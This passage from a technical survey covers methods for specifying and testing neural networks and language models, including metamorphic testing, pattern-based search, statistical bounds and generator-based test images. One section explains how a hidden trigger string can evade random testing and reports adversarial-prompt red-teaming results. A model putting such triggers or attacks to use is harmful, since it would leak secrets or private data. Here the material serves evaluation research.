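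| Search method | 1,000 doctored pictures | 10,000 doctored pictures |
|---|---|---|
| MLCheck, network surrogate | 100% | 100% |
| MLCheck, decision-tree surrogate | 3% | 0% |
| Adaptive random testing | 67% | 0% |

The choice of surrogate decided the result. A small network could imitate another network over 100 pixels, and a decision tree could not.

The number of inputs limits the search, rather than the real model's depth, because Z3 analyzes only the surrogate. Sharma and colleagues expect the solver to struggle with pictures of several thousand pixels, and the largest inputs they tried had 100 numbers, far fewer than DroNet's 40,000. The neural networks they tested had at most two hidden layers, so they haven't tested their claim about depth on deeper networks.

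### NOMOS transforms realistic inputs

NOMOS, the language that Christakis and colleagues designed for k-safety properties, needs neither a solver nor a surrogate. The user describes how to turn one input into another and how the two outputs must compare. One of their datasets, COMPAS, concerns the risk that a convicted person will reoffend. The rule that more felonies should never lower the predicted risk looks like this:

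```
input a;
var n := getFeat(a, 1);
var more := n + randInt(1, 10);
var b := setFeat(a, 1, more);
requires more <= 20;
output risk_a;
output risk_b;
{
  risk_a = predict(a)
  risk_b = predict(b)
}
ensures risk_a <= risk_b;
```

The "requires" line is the precondition and the "ensures" line is the postcondition. Between them, the user can put any Python code that calls the model. NOMOS compiles the specification into a program that draws a person at random from the test set, makes a copy with one to ten more felonies, and discards the pair if the total exceeds 20. The program then queries the model on both versions and compares the answers.

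Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. It dates from 1998 and suits programs for which nobody has a list of right answers, which is known as the oracle problem. For example, a tester may not know how many records a database search should return, but a search with looser conditions should never return fewer.

Christakis and colleagues wrote 32 properties and ran 5,000 tests of each, repeating everything with ten random seeds. At least one model violated 26 of the properties.

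| Task | Model | Properties violated | Distinct violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Network, 1,100 parameters | 7 of 12 | 960 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Decision tree | 6 of 12 | 295 |
| Credit risk | Network, 1,400 parameters | 6 of 10 | 295 |
| Credit risk | Decision tree | 6 of 10 | 287 |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional network | 1 of 1 | 16 |
| Spoken commands | Network, 1.6 million parameters | 1 of 1 | 14 |
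| Hotel reviews | Network, 160,000 parameters | 4 of 4 | 3,288 |
| Moon landing game | Trained controller | 2 of 2 | 3,459 |
| Walking robot game | Trained controller | 2 of 2 | 444 |

About 16% of the hotel-review tests found a violation, compared with 0.3% of the tests on digits. A property can hold simply because it concerns features that almost never affect the models' predictions. Four of the six properties that passed every test concern such features.

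The running times suggest that queries account for most of the testing time. For the networks other than the game controllers, 5,000 tests took between 5 and 20 minutes, and querying the model took 93% to 99% of that time. The game controllers took much longer to test, up to 2.5 hours for the moon landing and 13 hours for the robot, because a single test calls the controller at every step of every game.

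Developers can also use violations to improve a model. Christakis and colleagues started some of the moon lander's training games from positions that had exposed violations. The best controller from each run then had fewer violations in eight of ten comparisons and the same number in the other two.

### Metamorphic relations for language models

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. As with words, a gradient search can't change tokens in small steps. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) add that white-box verifiers don't scale to these models, lose too much precision and need weights that companies keep private.

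Metamorphic testing needs none of that. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as

$$R_i(x_1,\dots,x_n)\ \Rightarrow\ R_o(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)),\qquad n\ge 2$$

where f is the model, R with index i relates the inputs, and R with index o relates the outputs. This is a precondition and a postcondition over several runs, but the conditions can now be as loose as "one text is a paraphrase of the other". The researchers collected 191 such relations from 44 papers. Most require the output to stay the same after a change such as a typing error or a synonym. Others require it to change, as when somebody adds "not" to a sentence.

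Their tool, LLMorph, implements 36 of the relations. In an example from *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), GPT-4o is given a text stating that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and has to name features formed by glaciers using only that information. It correctly answers "unknown". After the tool adds random spaces to the text, the model answers "cirque". The tool reports a violation because the two answers differ, and it does not need the correct answer to do so.

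When the answer is a label, LLMorph compares the two labels directly. For free text, a small language model turns each answer into a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. A score of at least 0.8 counts as the same meaning, and the threshold for a different meaning is 0.4. The test result therefore depends on a second learned model, and often on a third, because LLMorph also uses a language model to write the paraphrases.

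Cho and colleagues ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, which newer models have long since overtaken. Each test takes two or three model calls. About 18% of the tests reported a violation, from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2. The researchers then read more than 900 of the reported violations and judged 62% to be real faults. That sample gave equal weight to every combination of model, task and relation, so multiplying 18% by 62% would not give the true fault rate.

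The false alarms show that preconditions about meaning are hard to write. One misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which is too garbled to be a fair test. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example that replacing a word with a synonym of the same sentiment should leave the predicted sentiment unchanged. But Cho and colleagues point out that replacing "great" with "superb" may correctly raise a sentiment score. Other false alarms come from comparing outputs. "Son" and "successor" both describe how Charles II was related to Charles I, yet the tool treats them as a contradiction. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) investigates whether testing improves when explanation methods select the words to edit and each edit is checked to ensure it preserves the meaning.

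Metamorphic testing also misses mistakes that a model makes consistently. In about 27% of the tests, the relation held even though the model's original answer was wrong. A model that gave the same answer to everything would satisfy every relation that requires equal outputs. But in 11% of the tests, the original answer was right and the relation failed, so a labelled test set would have missed the problem.

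A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single run may not confirm a counterexample. Cho and colleagues ran each of the 99,099 failing tests nine more times. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, though 62% failed in more than half.

### Patterns over text

Regular expressions, which describe sets of strings, avoid fuzzy comparisons. The pattern [0-9]{3}, for example, matches any three digits. *Validating Large Language Models with ReLM* (Kuchnik, Smith and Amvrosiadis, 2022) uses them to specify which outputs to look for. One of its tests is whether a model knows George Washington's birth date. A multiple-choice question with four dates can be too easy, because the model may be able to pick the right one from the year alone, and a free answer could be something other than a date, such as "on a farm". A pattern for month, day and year covers every possible date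 and nothing else. Of all these dates, GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, ranked 4 July 1732 first. The right date, 22 February 1732, was in its top ten.

ReLM turns the pattern into a graph in which every path spells a matching string, then converts the graph to use the model's tokens. A string can then have several paths, since even "The" can be split into tokens in four ways. Each step along a path has length −log p, where p is the probability of that token given the text so far. Adding these lengths is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path gives the most probable string. A standard shortest-path algorithm therefore finds matching strings in order of probability and never repeats a path.

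ReLM needs the probabilities of the next token, so it can't test a service that returns only text. The user also has to set a rule for which tokens the model may pick. Without one, nearly every string has a probability above zero, so almost any string would count as something the model can produce. For the tests on memorised text and insults, Kuchnik and colleagues allowed only the 40 most probable tokens at each step.

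The main experiment compared ReLM with random sampling at finding web addresses that GPT-2 XL had memorised. An address counted as valid if its page could be fetched. With 10,000 samples per method, ReLM found valid addresses 15 times as fast as the best version of random sampling, which wasted many queries on duplicates. In *Replicating ReLM Results*, Adamson and Song (2025) measured a speed-up of about ten times with 1,000 samples. They think the smaller sample explains the difference.

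Regular expressions match spelling rather than meaning, so Kuchnik and colleagues could search for six particular insults but not for every insulting sentence. Seemingly minor details of the test can also change the conclusion. They measured how strongly the model linked professions with men or women, using 5,000 samples for each. When words were split into tokens in the usual way, the associations followed familiar stereotypes. When they allowed every way of splitting and let the model generate the whole sentence, "art" dominated for both sexes.

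Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, replace the pattern with any deterministic program that reads a complete response and accepts or rejects it. Their tool computes bounds on the probability that the model's response to one prompt is acceptable. Suppose the tool has found an acceptable response with probability 0.6 and an unacceptable one with probability 0.3. The remaining 0.1 belongs to responses it hasn't explored, so the probability of an acceptable response is between 0.6 and 0.7. The tool then extends the most probable unfinished response, which narrows the range. The researchers prove that no other order reaches a given precision with fewer runs of the model.

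BEAVER tested models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language. It proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method with the same budget, in fewer runs of the model. These results are proofs, and the largest model tested has about 500 times as many parameters as the largest network in the verification competition, which has 138 million. Proofs at this scale are possible because the prompt is fixed, so the input region is a single point. A proof for one prompt doesn't carry over to the same prompt with one word changed. Long responses are also harder to verify, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length.

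### From logic to questions

A tester can also start from a logical formula whose truth a program can compute, and turn it into a question. *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this with facts from sources such as Wikipedia. Its tool, Drowzee, combines the facts using "and", "or", "not" and time operators such as "at some point", "throughout" and "until".

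Take the fact that the Victorian era lasted from 1837 to 1901, and the formula

$$F_{[0,40]}\ \text{Victorian era}$$

which is true in a given year if the era includes at least one moment from 0 to 40 years later. The logic programming language Prolog works out that this holds for every year from 1797 to 1901, so the right answer for 1800 is yes. If the formula instead requires the era to last throughout the period from 30 to 50 years later, it holds only from 1807 to 1851, and the answer for 1800 is no. Formulas can be nested to any depth, and Prolog still computes the answer.

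Each test is a single question, which the model must answer with yes, no or "I don't know" and an explanation. Drowzee compares the structure of the explanation with the correct reasoning, again using a measure of similarity. Across nine models, 24.7% to 59.8% of answers contained errors when the question had no time operators, and 16.7% to 39.2% did when it had them. Some of those errors may come from the wording. The templates produce questions about whether an event "finally" happened within a time frame after a given year, which is unnatural English, although a language model polishes the questions afterwards.

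LogicAsker, a tool described in *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024), tests models without relying on factual knowledge. It chains rules of inference to a chosen length and fills them with arbitrary content, such as "If John plays tennis, then it will snow." The answer depends only on the form of the argument, so a model could not have memorised it.

### What a run without violations proves

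Suppose a tester draws n prompts independently from some distribution and finds no violation. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes it 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. For n = 3,000, the bound is one prompt in a thousand. If a million such prompts arrive each day, that rate still allows 1,000 violations. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million tests.

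Chaudhary and colleagues built their language, Lumos, for statements of this kind. The user writes a program that generates random prompts. One program generates a conversation by walking at random through a graph of related questions. Lumos samples independent prompts, counts the acceptable responses and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, which also works when some tests fail. If none fail after n tests, the usual two-sided interval gives an upper bound of about 3.7/n on the failure probability. In one experiment, the vision-language model Qwen-VL had at most a 10% chance of giving a safe response when a car was turning right in the rain.

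An experiment with NOMOS shows that a network can break a rule and still pass a run of thousands of tests. One COMPAS rule requires that more prior offences never lower the predicted risk. The network averaged 0.5 distinct violations per run of 5,000 tests, so at least five of the ten runs found none. A tester who saw only one of these clean runs could correctly conclude that the violation rate was below 0.06%, as the actual rate was about 0.01%.

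The formula also requires independent samples. Cho and colleagues applied many relations to the same 1,000 texts from each dataset, so their tests overlap, and counting every test in n would overstate the evidence. In MLCheck, a solver chooses the inputs, so the bound doesn't apply to its results.

### Is scale free?

3/n does not depend on the number of parameters or the length of the input, so larger models and longer inputs don't require more tests, but they do make each test take more computation. A standard language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to write one token, so a test on a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 47 times as much computation as the same test on GPT-2 XL. Cho and colleagues sampled their datasets to reduce computation, and had Hermes 2 write the paraphrases partly because OpenAI limited how fast they could query GPT-4.

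Better models also require more tests because they produce fewer violations. If a fraction p of random tests reveal a violation, finding one takes 1/p tests on average, which is about six at a rate of 18% but 10,000 at 0.01%. When the automatic judge is unreliable, a person also has to check the results. At one minute each, the 99,099 violations that LLMorph reported would take about 1,650 hours to check.

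### When an adversary chooses the input

The bound limits how often violations occur in the distribution that the tester sampled, but an adversary chooses inputs deliberately. Suppose a model reveals a secret whenever the prompt contains one particular string of eight letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so testing 3,000 prompts with random strings will almost certainly find no violations. The resulting bound of 0.1% is correct for prompts with random strings, but an adversary who knows the string can get the secret every time.

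Even an adversary with no special knowledge can keep sending prompts until one causes a violation. If the violation rate is one in a thousand, 3,000 prompts give a 95% chance of at least one violation, by the same arithmetic that gave the bound. Wadhwa and colleagues make a similar point about repeated responses to a single prompt. An evaluation that samples only a few responses will rarely include the unlikely ones.

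Testers can include attacks in the distribution they sample from. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled adversarial instructions wrapped around ordinary requests, and concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of them made the response risky, for every model and task they tried. Using Lumos, Chaudhary and colleagues found that the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. High rates like these are strong evidence of a weakness, but a low rate would apply only to the kinds of attack the tester included.

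## Constraints on what an image shows, using learned components

The rule "if a stop sign is visible, the car brakes" cannot practically be written as a formula over pixels, because signs vary in size, angle, position and shade. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that such a formula could itself be used as the detector, making machine learning unnecessary.

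One remedy is to put a trained detector g into the formula, so that "g outputs yes for this picture" stands for "a stop sign is visible". The other is to train an image generator to produce pictures that meet the precondition, which leaves only the postcondition to check. Both replace a definition with a component learned from examples, so the specification itself can be wrong.

### A trained network as a predicate

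Xie and colleagues call the detector a specification network. Their language, NESAL (Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language), lets a formula refer to several networks. If f is the network under test and g is the detector, the stop-sign rule is

```
{ x1 = x2 }
  y1 <- f(x1)  and  y2 <- g(x2)
{ y2 = yes  ->  y1 = decelerate }
```

The first line constrains the inputs by giving both networks the same picture. The second line runs the networks, and the third constrains their outputs. The "if" part of the rule concerns an output of g, so it belongs in the postcondition, like the collision probability in the DroNet rule.

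To test the rule, the tool writes both networks and the negated postcondition as one system of constraints and passes it to a solver. Suppose a "picture" is a single number x from 0 to 1, g outputs yes when max(0, x − 0.5) is positive, and f brakes when max(0, x − 0.6) is positive. The solver then looks for a solution to

$$v=\max(0,\,x-0.5)\ \wedge\ w=\max(0,\,x-0.6)\ \wedge\ v>0\ \wedge\ w=0$$

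and finds one wherever x is above 0.5 and at most 0.6.

Whether x = 0.55 is a real violation depends on which pictures actually show a stop sign, and the formula doesn't contain that information. If only pictures with x above 0.6 show one, g was wrong and the counterexample is a false alarm. If every picture with x above 0.4 shows one, the violation is real, but both networks also miss the signs between 0.4 and 0.5, and the solver will never report those misses.

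To avoid such shared mistakes, Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that researchers could publish specification networks, or regulators and inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply them. A high test score for g is not enough, because the solver searches all permitted inputs for a disagreement between the networks, and any mistake that g makes and f doesn't counts as a disagreement. For example, a detector that is right on 99% of photographs may still output yes for some pattern of noise.

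### What the NESAL experiments found

Xie and colleagues built their verifier by modifying Marabou to accept several networks at once and to track which variables belong to which. They tested three properties on handwritten digits and on ten classes of German traffic signs:

- if g detects class c, f must output class c;
- if the picture resembles the training data and f outputs class c, f must be confident;
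- f and g must compute nearly the same function.

The networks were tiny (the largest had three hidden layers of 35 neurons), and the traffic sign images were only 16 by 16 pixels. Each of the 2,200 tasks had a 30-minute limit on a computer with 8 GB of memory. On the digits, the verifier found a counterexample in every task except one, which timed out. On the traffic signs, it proved the first property for every network and always found counterexamples to the other two.

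The proofs are surprising because the formula puts no limit on the input, so two separately trained networks would have to agree on every possible list of 256 numbers for which g outputs yes. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution explains this. Alternatively, some of the specification networks, which had three hidden layers of five neurons, may never output yes. The "if" part would then be false for every picture, and the property would hold trivially. A tester can check for this with one more query, asking the solver for any picture that g accepts.

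The second property addresses a problem with global rules, which is that their counterexamples are usually noise. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that most attempts to define correctness for a network depend on the data manifold, the inputs the network will actually meet in use. Xie and colleagues approximate it with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress a picture and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder tends to do this badly for pictures unlike its training data, so the rule applies only where

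$$\|x-g(x)\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

with g now standing for the autoencoder. Without this condition, none of the counterexamples that Xie and colleagues looked at resembled a digit. With it, they show two that do. The solver can still return any picture that the autoencoder happens to reconstruct well, whether or not a camera or a pen could produce it.

Neider, one of NESAL's designers, later co-wrote a research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026). It proposes that each detection come with its evidence, an estimate of uncertainty and the conditions under which it is reliable, and that the detector report "unknown" when those conditions fail. A rule about stop signs would then also have to state what the car does when the detector reports "unknown", such as slowing down.

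### Attaching the detector near the output

Xie and colleagues' solver has to handle both networks starting from the pixels, which is infeasible for a large camera network. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) avoided most of this work in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, which studies a network developed by Audi. The network takes camera images and computes the next point and direction for a car to follow. One rule was that the network must never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

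They trained a small classifier, called an input property characteriser, in place of a separate detector. It takes the values of neurons in one of the network's last layers as input and outputs whether the road bends to the right. The verifier then searches for values at that layer that make the characteriser output yes and the network steer far left. It analyses only the layers after that one, so the size of the earlier layers doesn't matter. Every picture produces some values at that layer, so if no possible values break the rule, no picture that the characteriser recognises as showing a right bend breaks it either.

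A proof usually fails if every possible list of neuron values is allowed. Cheng and colleagues therefore recorded the smallest and largest value of each neuron on the training data, and sometimes of the difference between neighbouring neurons, and searched only within those ranges. The data came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and lanes. A proof holds only while the values stay within the ranges, so the car needs a monitor that warns when one falls outside.

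With this assumption, they proved rules such as the one about steering far left. They could not prove that the network never suggests going straight when the road bends right, and they suspect the network itself is limited. A counterexample from this method is harder to interpret than usual because it is a list of neuron values, which may not correspond to any image.

What the characteriser can detect also depends on the network under test. For some features, such as traffic in neighbouring lanes, the characteriser did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues explain that as a network computes its output, it discards information it doesn't need. If the early layers lose information about the bend in fog, the characteriser and the steering could fail together. NESAL's separate detector is meant to avoid this shared failure, but the solver then has to handle a second complete network.

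Cheng and colleagues define γ as the probability that an input has the property but the characteriser outputs no. The proof doesn't cover those inputs, so they claim a guarantee with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network behaved safely on the training pictures the characteriser missed. When the property is rare, this figure can make the proof seem more complete than it is. Suppose the road bends right in 10% of pictures and the characteriser misses 5% of those. Then γ is 0.5% and the guarantee is 99.5%, but the proof leaves out one in 20 pictures of right-hand bends.

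### Generating the pictures instead

A generator G turns a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, into a picture. If it draws only pictures that meet the precondition, the rule becomes

$$\forall z\in Z:\ Q\big(N(G(z))\big)$$

where Z is the set of permitted codes, N is the network under test and Q is the postcondition. G and N together form one larger network whose input region can be a simple box, so in principle the methods for ordinary properties apply again.

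One of Fischer and colleagues' DL2 queries does this for digits. It searches for 100 numbers between −1 and 1 from which a generator, conditioned on the digit 1, produces an image that a classifier classifies as a 7. The query needs no reference image or distance limit, but it assumes that the generated image really shows a 1.

Verifiers can use the same construction. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a combined network that takes latent codes as input, with rules written in VNN-LIB. One rule requires the controller to predict a right turn whenever the image shows one. VNN-LIB cannot directly describe a right turn in an image, so a region of latent space has to represent it.

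### From a driving rule to test pictures

*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) starts from if-then requirements written in restricted English. Under one of them, the network under test must not accelerate when another vehicle is at most 10 metres ahead in its lane. The precondition uses "and", "or" and "not" to combine terms from a fixed glossary, and each term names a semantic feature that is either present or absent. For example, "within 10 meters" is three narrower distance bands joined by "or". The postcondition is the inequality acceleration ≤ 0.

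This rule comes from Virginia's driving code but is deliberately less strict than the law. Its precondition covers fewer situations, and its postcondition forbids accelerating but doesn't require braking. Any behavior that breaks the rule should therefore also break the law.

The method has four steps:

1. Label every training picture with the glossary terms that apply to it.
2. Keep only the pictures whose labels satisfy the precondition.
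3. Fine-tune an image generator on those pictures, using the precondition as their caption.
4. Generate new pictures from that caption and random latent codes, run the network on them, and check the postcondition.

The labelling in the first step is automatic. For handwritten digits, a program measures thickness, slant and height. For driving scenes from the CARLA simulator, it uses a scene graph, which records objects and their relations. If the test car is in lane 1, car 17 is in lane 2, and lane 2 is left of lane 1, the program derives that car 17 is "in the lane to the left". For photographs, a vision-language model answers questions such as whether the animal has feathers.

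The generator is Flux, a diffusion model with 12 billion parameters that turns noise into a picture in stages, guided by text. Prompting it with the precondition alone worked badly for driving because cars faced the wrong way and the camera height varied. Mozumder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it separately for each requirement using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. On digits, when they trained one adaptation for several requirements, the pictures met the preconditions less often.

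### How well the pictures match the rule

The main evaluation covers 19 requirements on digits, faces and driving scenes. On average, 91.9% of the generated pictures met their precondition. For driving the average was only 82.3%, and individual requirements ranged from 65% to 97%.

Another set of learned components, classifiers that each detect one glossary term, produced those percentages. The classifiers confirmed only 85.2% of real face photographs whose labels satisfied the preconditions, and 54.6% of those labeled "wearing eyeglasses and has wavy hair". Mozumder and colleagues found wrong labels on five of the ten rejected photographs they examined. One showed no glasses and four showed no wavy hair. The true share of valid generated pictures could therefore be higher or lower than 91.9%.

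They measured realism with the kernel inception distance (KID), which compares generated and real pictures using features computed by a standard image network. They measured diversity with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence between the distributions of glossary terms in the two sets. Lower is better for both. "Prompted" means the original Flux model, and "tuned" means the version with LoRA.

| Precondition | KID, prompted | KID, tuned | JS, prompted | JS, tuned |
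|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle close ahead in the same lane | 0.149 | 0.036 | 0.071 | 0.043 |
| Green light and no vehicle close ahead | 0.312 | 0.035 | 0.217 | 0.048 |
| Very low handwritten 0 | 0.226 | 0.019 | 0.197 | 0.004 |
| Bald person with eyeglasses | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.017 |

Fine-tuning helped much more with digits and driving scenes than with faces, which Flux could already draw well. The diversity measure covers only features that have a glossary term. If no term describes the trees, a generator could draw the same tree every time without lowering its score.

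### Which failures are real

Mozumder and colleagues ran 1,000 tests per requirement, repeated this ten times, and found failures for 17 of the 19 requirements. For example, one network often failed to slow down for a red or yellow light, and a classifier did not recognise plainly visible eyeglasses on faces. They report false positive rates below 11.5%, but they calculate this rate by dividing the number of failures on invalid pictures by the number of all tests. A developer reading the failures needs to know what share of them are spurious.

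The difference is large when real failures are rare. Suppose a generator draws 1,000 pictures and 5% of them miss the precondition. That leaves 950 valid pictures, and if the network fails on 2% of those, there are 19 real failures. The other 50 pictures can add anything from 0 to 50 spurious ones:

| Invalid pictures that break the postcondition | Spurious failures | Real failures | Spurious share of failures |
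|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| 50% | 25 | 19 | 57% |
| 100% | 50 | 19 | 72% |

In the last row, Mozumder and colleagues' measure would give a false positive rate of 5%, although almost three-quarters of the failures are spurious. In general, if m is the share of invalid pictures, s is the rate at which they break the postcondition, and r is the failure rate on valid pictures, the spurious share is

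$$\frac{ms}{ms+(1-m)r}$$

The value of s depends on what the generator got wrong. If it was supposed to draw a thick 3 and drew a thin one, the right answer is still 3, so a good classifier passes and s is low. If it left out the eyeglasses, a good classifier "fails" nearly every time, so s is high. The spurious share rises as the network improves. With s at 50%, reducing the real failure rate from 2% to 0.2% raises the spurious share from 57% to 93%.

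For example, one requirement is that the car must accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. About 11.3% of the tests failed. The researchers examined 30 of the failures and found a vehicle within 10 metres in every one, so the network was right not to accelerate. The reported false positive rate is 11.3%, but all the sampled failures were spurious. The requirement is still among the 17.

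### The researchers' replies

Mozumder and colleagues checked failures by hand in the ten cases where fewer than 90% of tests passed, using 30 pictures per case. Several of them judged each picture independently. They agreed that all the pictures were realistic, disagreed about the precondition for only 1.7%, and found that most failures were valid except for the green-light rule. This is good evidence for those ten cases. But they left out requirements with few failures, reasoning that developers can easily sort through a small number. Spurious failures could most easily outnumber real ones for those requirements, as in the example above, where at least 93% of tests pass.

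They also argue that the classifiers reject many valid pictures. The driving requirement with the lowest match concerns a car in the leftmost lane, outside an intersection. All but one of the sampled pictures that the classifiers rejected clearly met this requirement.

Another reply is that false alarms help developers correct the specification. Most failures to slow for a red light involved a light far down the road, so a developer might add "within 25 meters" to the rule. For the green-light rule, the researchers suspected that the generator had not learned exact distances. After they removed pictures with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead from the generator's training data, only one of 1,000 new tests failed, again on an invalid picture. But the original rule covers a car 20 metres ahead, so the new tests probably leave out some situations in which the network should accelerate.

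A tester could also filter the pictures with a classifier before running the network. In the example above, a classifier that judges 95% of valid and 95% of invalid pictures correctly would keep about 902 valid pictures and two or three invalid ones, so at most about 12% of the failures would be spurious. This assumes that the classifier and the generator make unrelated mistakes. If both learned from the same wrong labels, the classifier will accept some of the generator's worst pictures.

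Mozumder and colleagues also applied the method to three ImageNet classifiers, with rules such as "an animal with an exoskeleton, antennae and six legs is some kind of insect". Between 93.7% and 99.5% of tests passed. They estimate a false positive rate of 2.3% for the insect rule. At most 6.3% of tests failed, so more than a third of that rule's failures were spurious by the same definition. Some of the remaining failures are debatable, such as a moth on a daisy that the classifiers labelled as a flower.

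### Changing one feature at a time

A follow-up, *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a network relies on features that shouldn't matter. It starts with pictures on which the network obeys a rule. An image-editing model then changes one feature that the precondition doesn't mention, such as the colour of the car in front. If the network now breaks the rule, a vision-language model describes how the two pictures differ, and the tool groups similar descriptions to find a likely cause.

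The user organises the features in a tree, so the tool can go from "colour" to particular colours, and the vision-language model can add new ones. For the rule against accelerating towards a close vehicle, repainting that vehicle blue, green or teal (which was not in the user's tree) consistently led to failures. For four of the seven driving rules, changing the background caused no failures.

A failure is easier to explain when the test edits a picture that already passed, but the edit must leave the precondition true. The tool's search assumes this and checks only the postcondition. In the evaluation, a classifier judged that some background edits for the green-light rule produced pictures that violated the precondition. Adding a dust storm to pictures from Mars rovers made a network miss large rocks. A thick enough storm could also hide the rocks, and a tester would then have to decide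 whether the rule still applies.

### What the learned parts cost

A generator can make the search much smaller. DL2's query has 100 unknowns, while even a small digit picture has 784 pixels. But each gradient step has to run and differentiate the generator as well as the network. If the search fails, pictures that the generator can't produce remain untested.

RBT4DNN samples the latent codes at random instead of searching them, which works with any network that returns outputs. Two driving requirements had no failures in 10,000 tests, so by the 3/n rule the failure rate is below about 0.03%. That bound covers only the pictures this generator draws, including the invalid ones. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) adds a search, using gradients in each test to steer a diffusion model towards a picture that causes a chosen failure.

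The generator can be far larger than the network under test. Flux has almost 90 times as many parameters as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition, so the tools entered there cannot prove anything about the generator and the network together. Running the generator is practical, but each test picture needs a pass through the full diffusion process. Fine-tuning took an average of 82.5 minutes per driving requirement on one data-centre graphics processor, or about ten hours for all seven. Each new requirement needs its own fine-tuning and enough labelled pictures that already satisfy it.

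## What comparisons between tools show about expressiveness and scale

Most of the experiments above ran a few tools on problems that the researchers themselves chose, so nobody can rank the tools by those success rates. Nagisetty and colleagues, however, compared CGDTest with 32 other methods on the same problems, and VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, runs its entrants on shared sets of networks and rules.

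### CGDTest's experiment on images

The image classifiers in this experiment had between 6,000 and 138 million parameters. For each network, Nagisetty and colleagues picked 25 test pictures at random and gave every tool 600 seconds per picture on a machine with a four-core laptop processor and 16 GB of memory. The tools searched for three kinds of adversarial example: those inside an ℓ∞ ball, disguised ones, in which the true class ranks second, and flow-based ones, in which pixels move instead of changing brightness.

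The score is PAR2, a standard measure in solver competitions:

$$\text{PAR2} = \sum_{i\ \text{solved}} t_i \;+\; 2T\cdot(\text{number of unsolved instances})$$

Here tᵢ is the time spent on a solved instance and T is the time limit. A lower score is better, and each failure adds 1,200 seconds.

| Tool | ℓ∞ ball | Disguised | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGDTest | 18,476 | 143,011 | 45,171 |
| AutoAttack (a set of gradient attacks) | 17,459 | – | – |
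| Crown-IBP (verifier) | 585,099 | 606,400 | – |
| Marabou (verifier) | 703,057 | 728,377 | – |
| Genetic algorithm | 703,212 | 735,509 | 761,187 |
| Random fuzzing | 734,822 | 780,000 | 780,000 |

A dash means the tool could not test for that constraint. Nagisetty and colleagues don't state the number of instances, but random fuzzing scored exactly 780,000 on two constraints, which is the score for 650 failures. With 25 pictures per network, that implies 26 networks.

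The totals also bound the number of instances each tool solved. CGDTest's total of 18,476 on the ℓ∞ ball allows at most 15 failures, so it solved at least 635 of the 650 instances. By the same calculation, it solved at least 531 on the disguised constraint and at least 613 on the flow constraint. Crown-IBP solved between 163 and 324 of the ℓ∞ problems, depending on how long each one took.

If at least 635 of the 650 balls contained an adversarial example, the verifiers' ability to prove robustness could help them on at most 15. The radius may explain this, because a wider ball makes an attack easier and a proof harder. The paper gives two conflicting values for the radius, 0.2 and 0.02. If pixels range from 0 to 1, these let each pixel change by 51 or about 5 of the 255 steps of brightness. Two of the competition's benchmarks for CIFAR-10 classifiers allow changes of between 1 and 8 steps.

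The results are totals over all the networks, so they give only indirect evidence about the largest one, which has 138 million parameters and was tested on 25 pictures. CGDTest failed at most 15 times in total on the ℓ∞ ball, so it must have succeeded on at least 10 of the 25 pictures for that network. It could have failed up to 37 times in total on the flow constraint and up to 119 times on the disguised constraint, so for either constraint it may have failed on all 25. The published scores therefore support CGDTest's scalability for ordinary adversarial examples, but they don't establish it for the two constraints that make the tool unusual.

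### The 309% and 1,500% improvements

Nagisetty and colleagues report that CGDTest improved on the next best tool by 309.13% on the disguised constraint. That figure comes from the wrong column. It compares CGDTest's disguised score with Crown-IBP's score for the ℓ∞ ball:

$$\frac{585{,}099-143{,}011}{143{,}011}\approx 309\%,\qquad \frac{606{,}400-143{,}011}{143{,}011}\approx 324\%$$

The right-hand calculation uses Crown-IBP's disguised score, so the mistake slightly understates CGDTest's lead.

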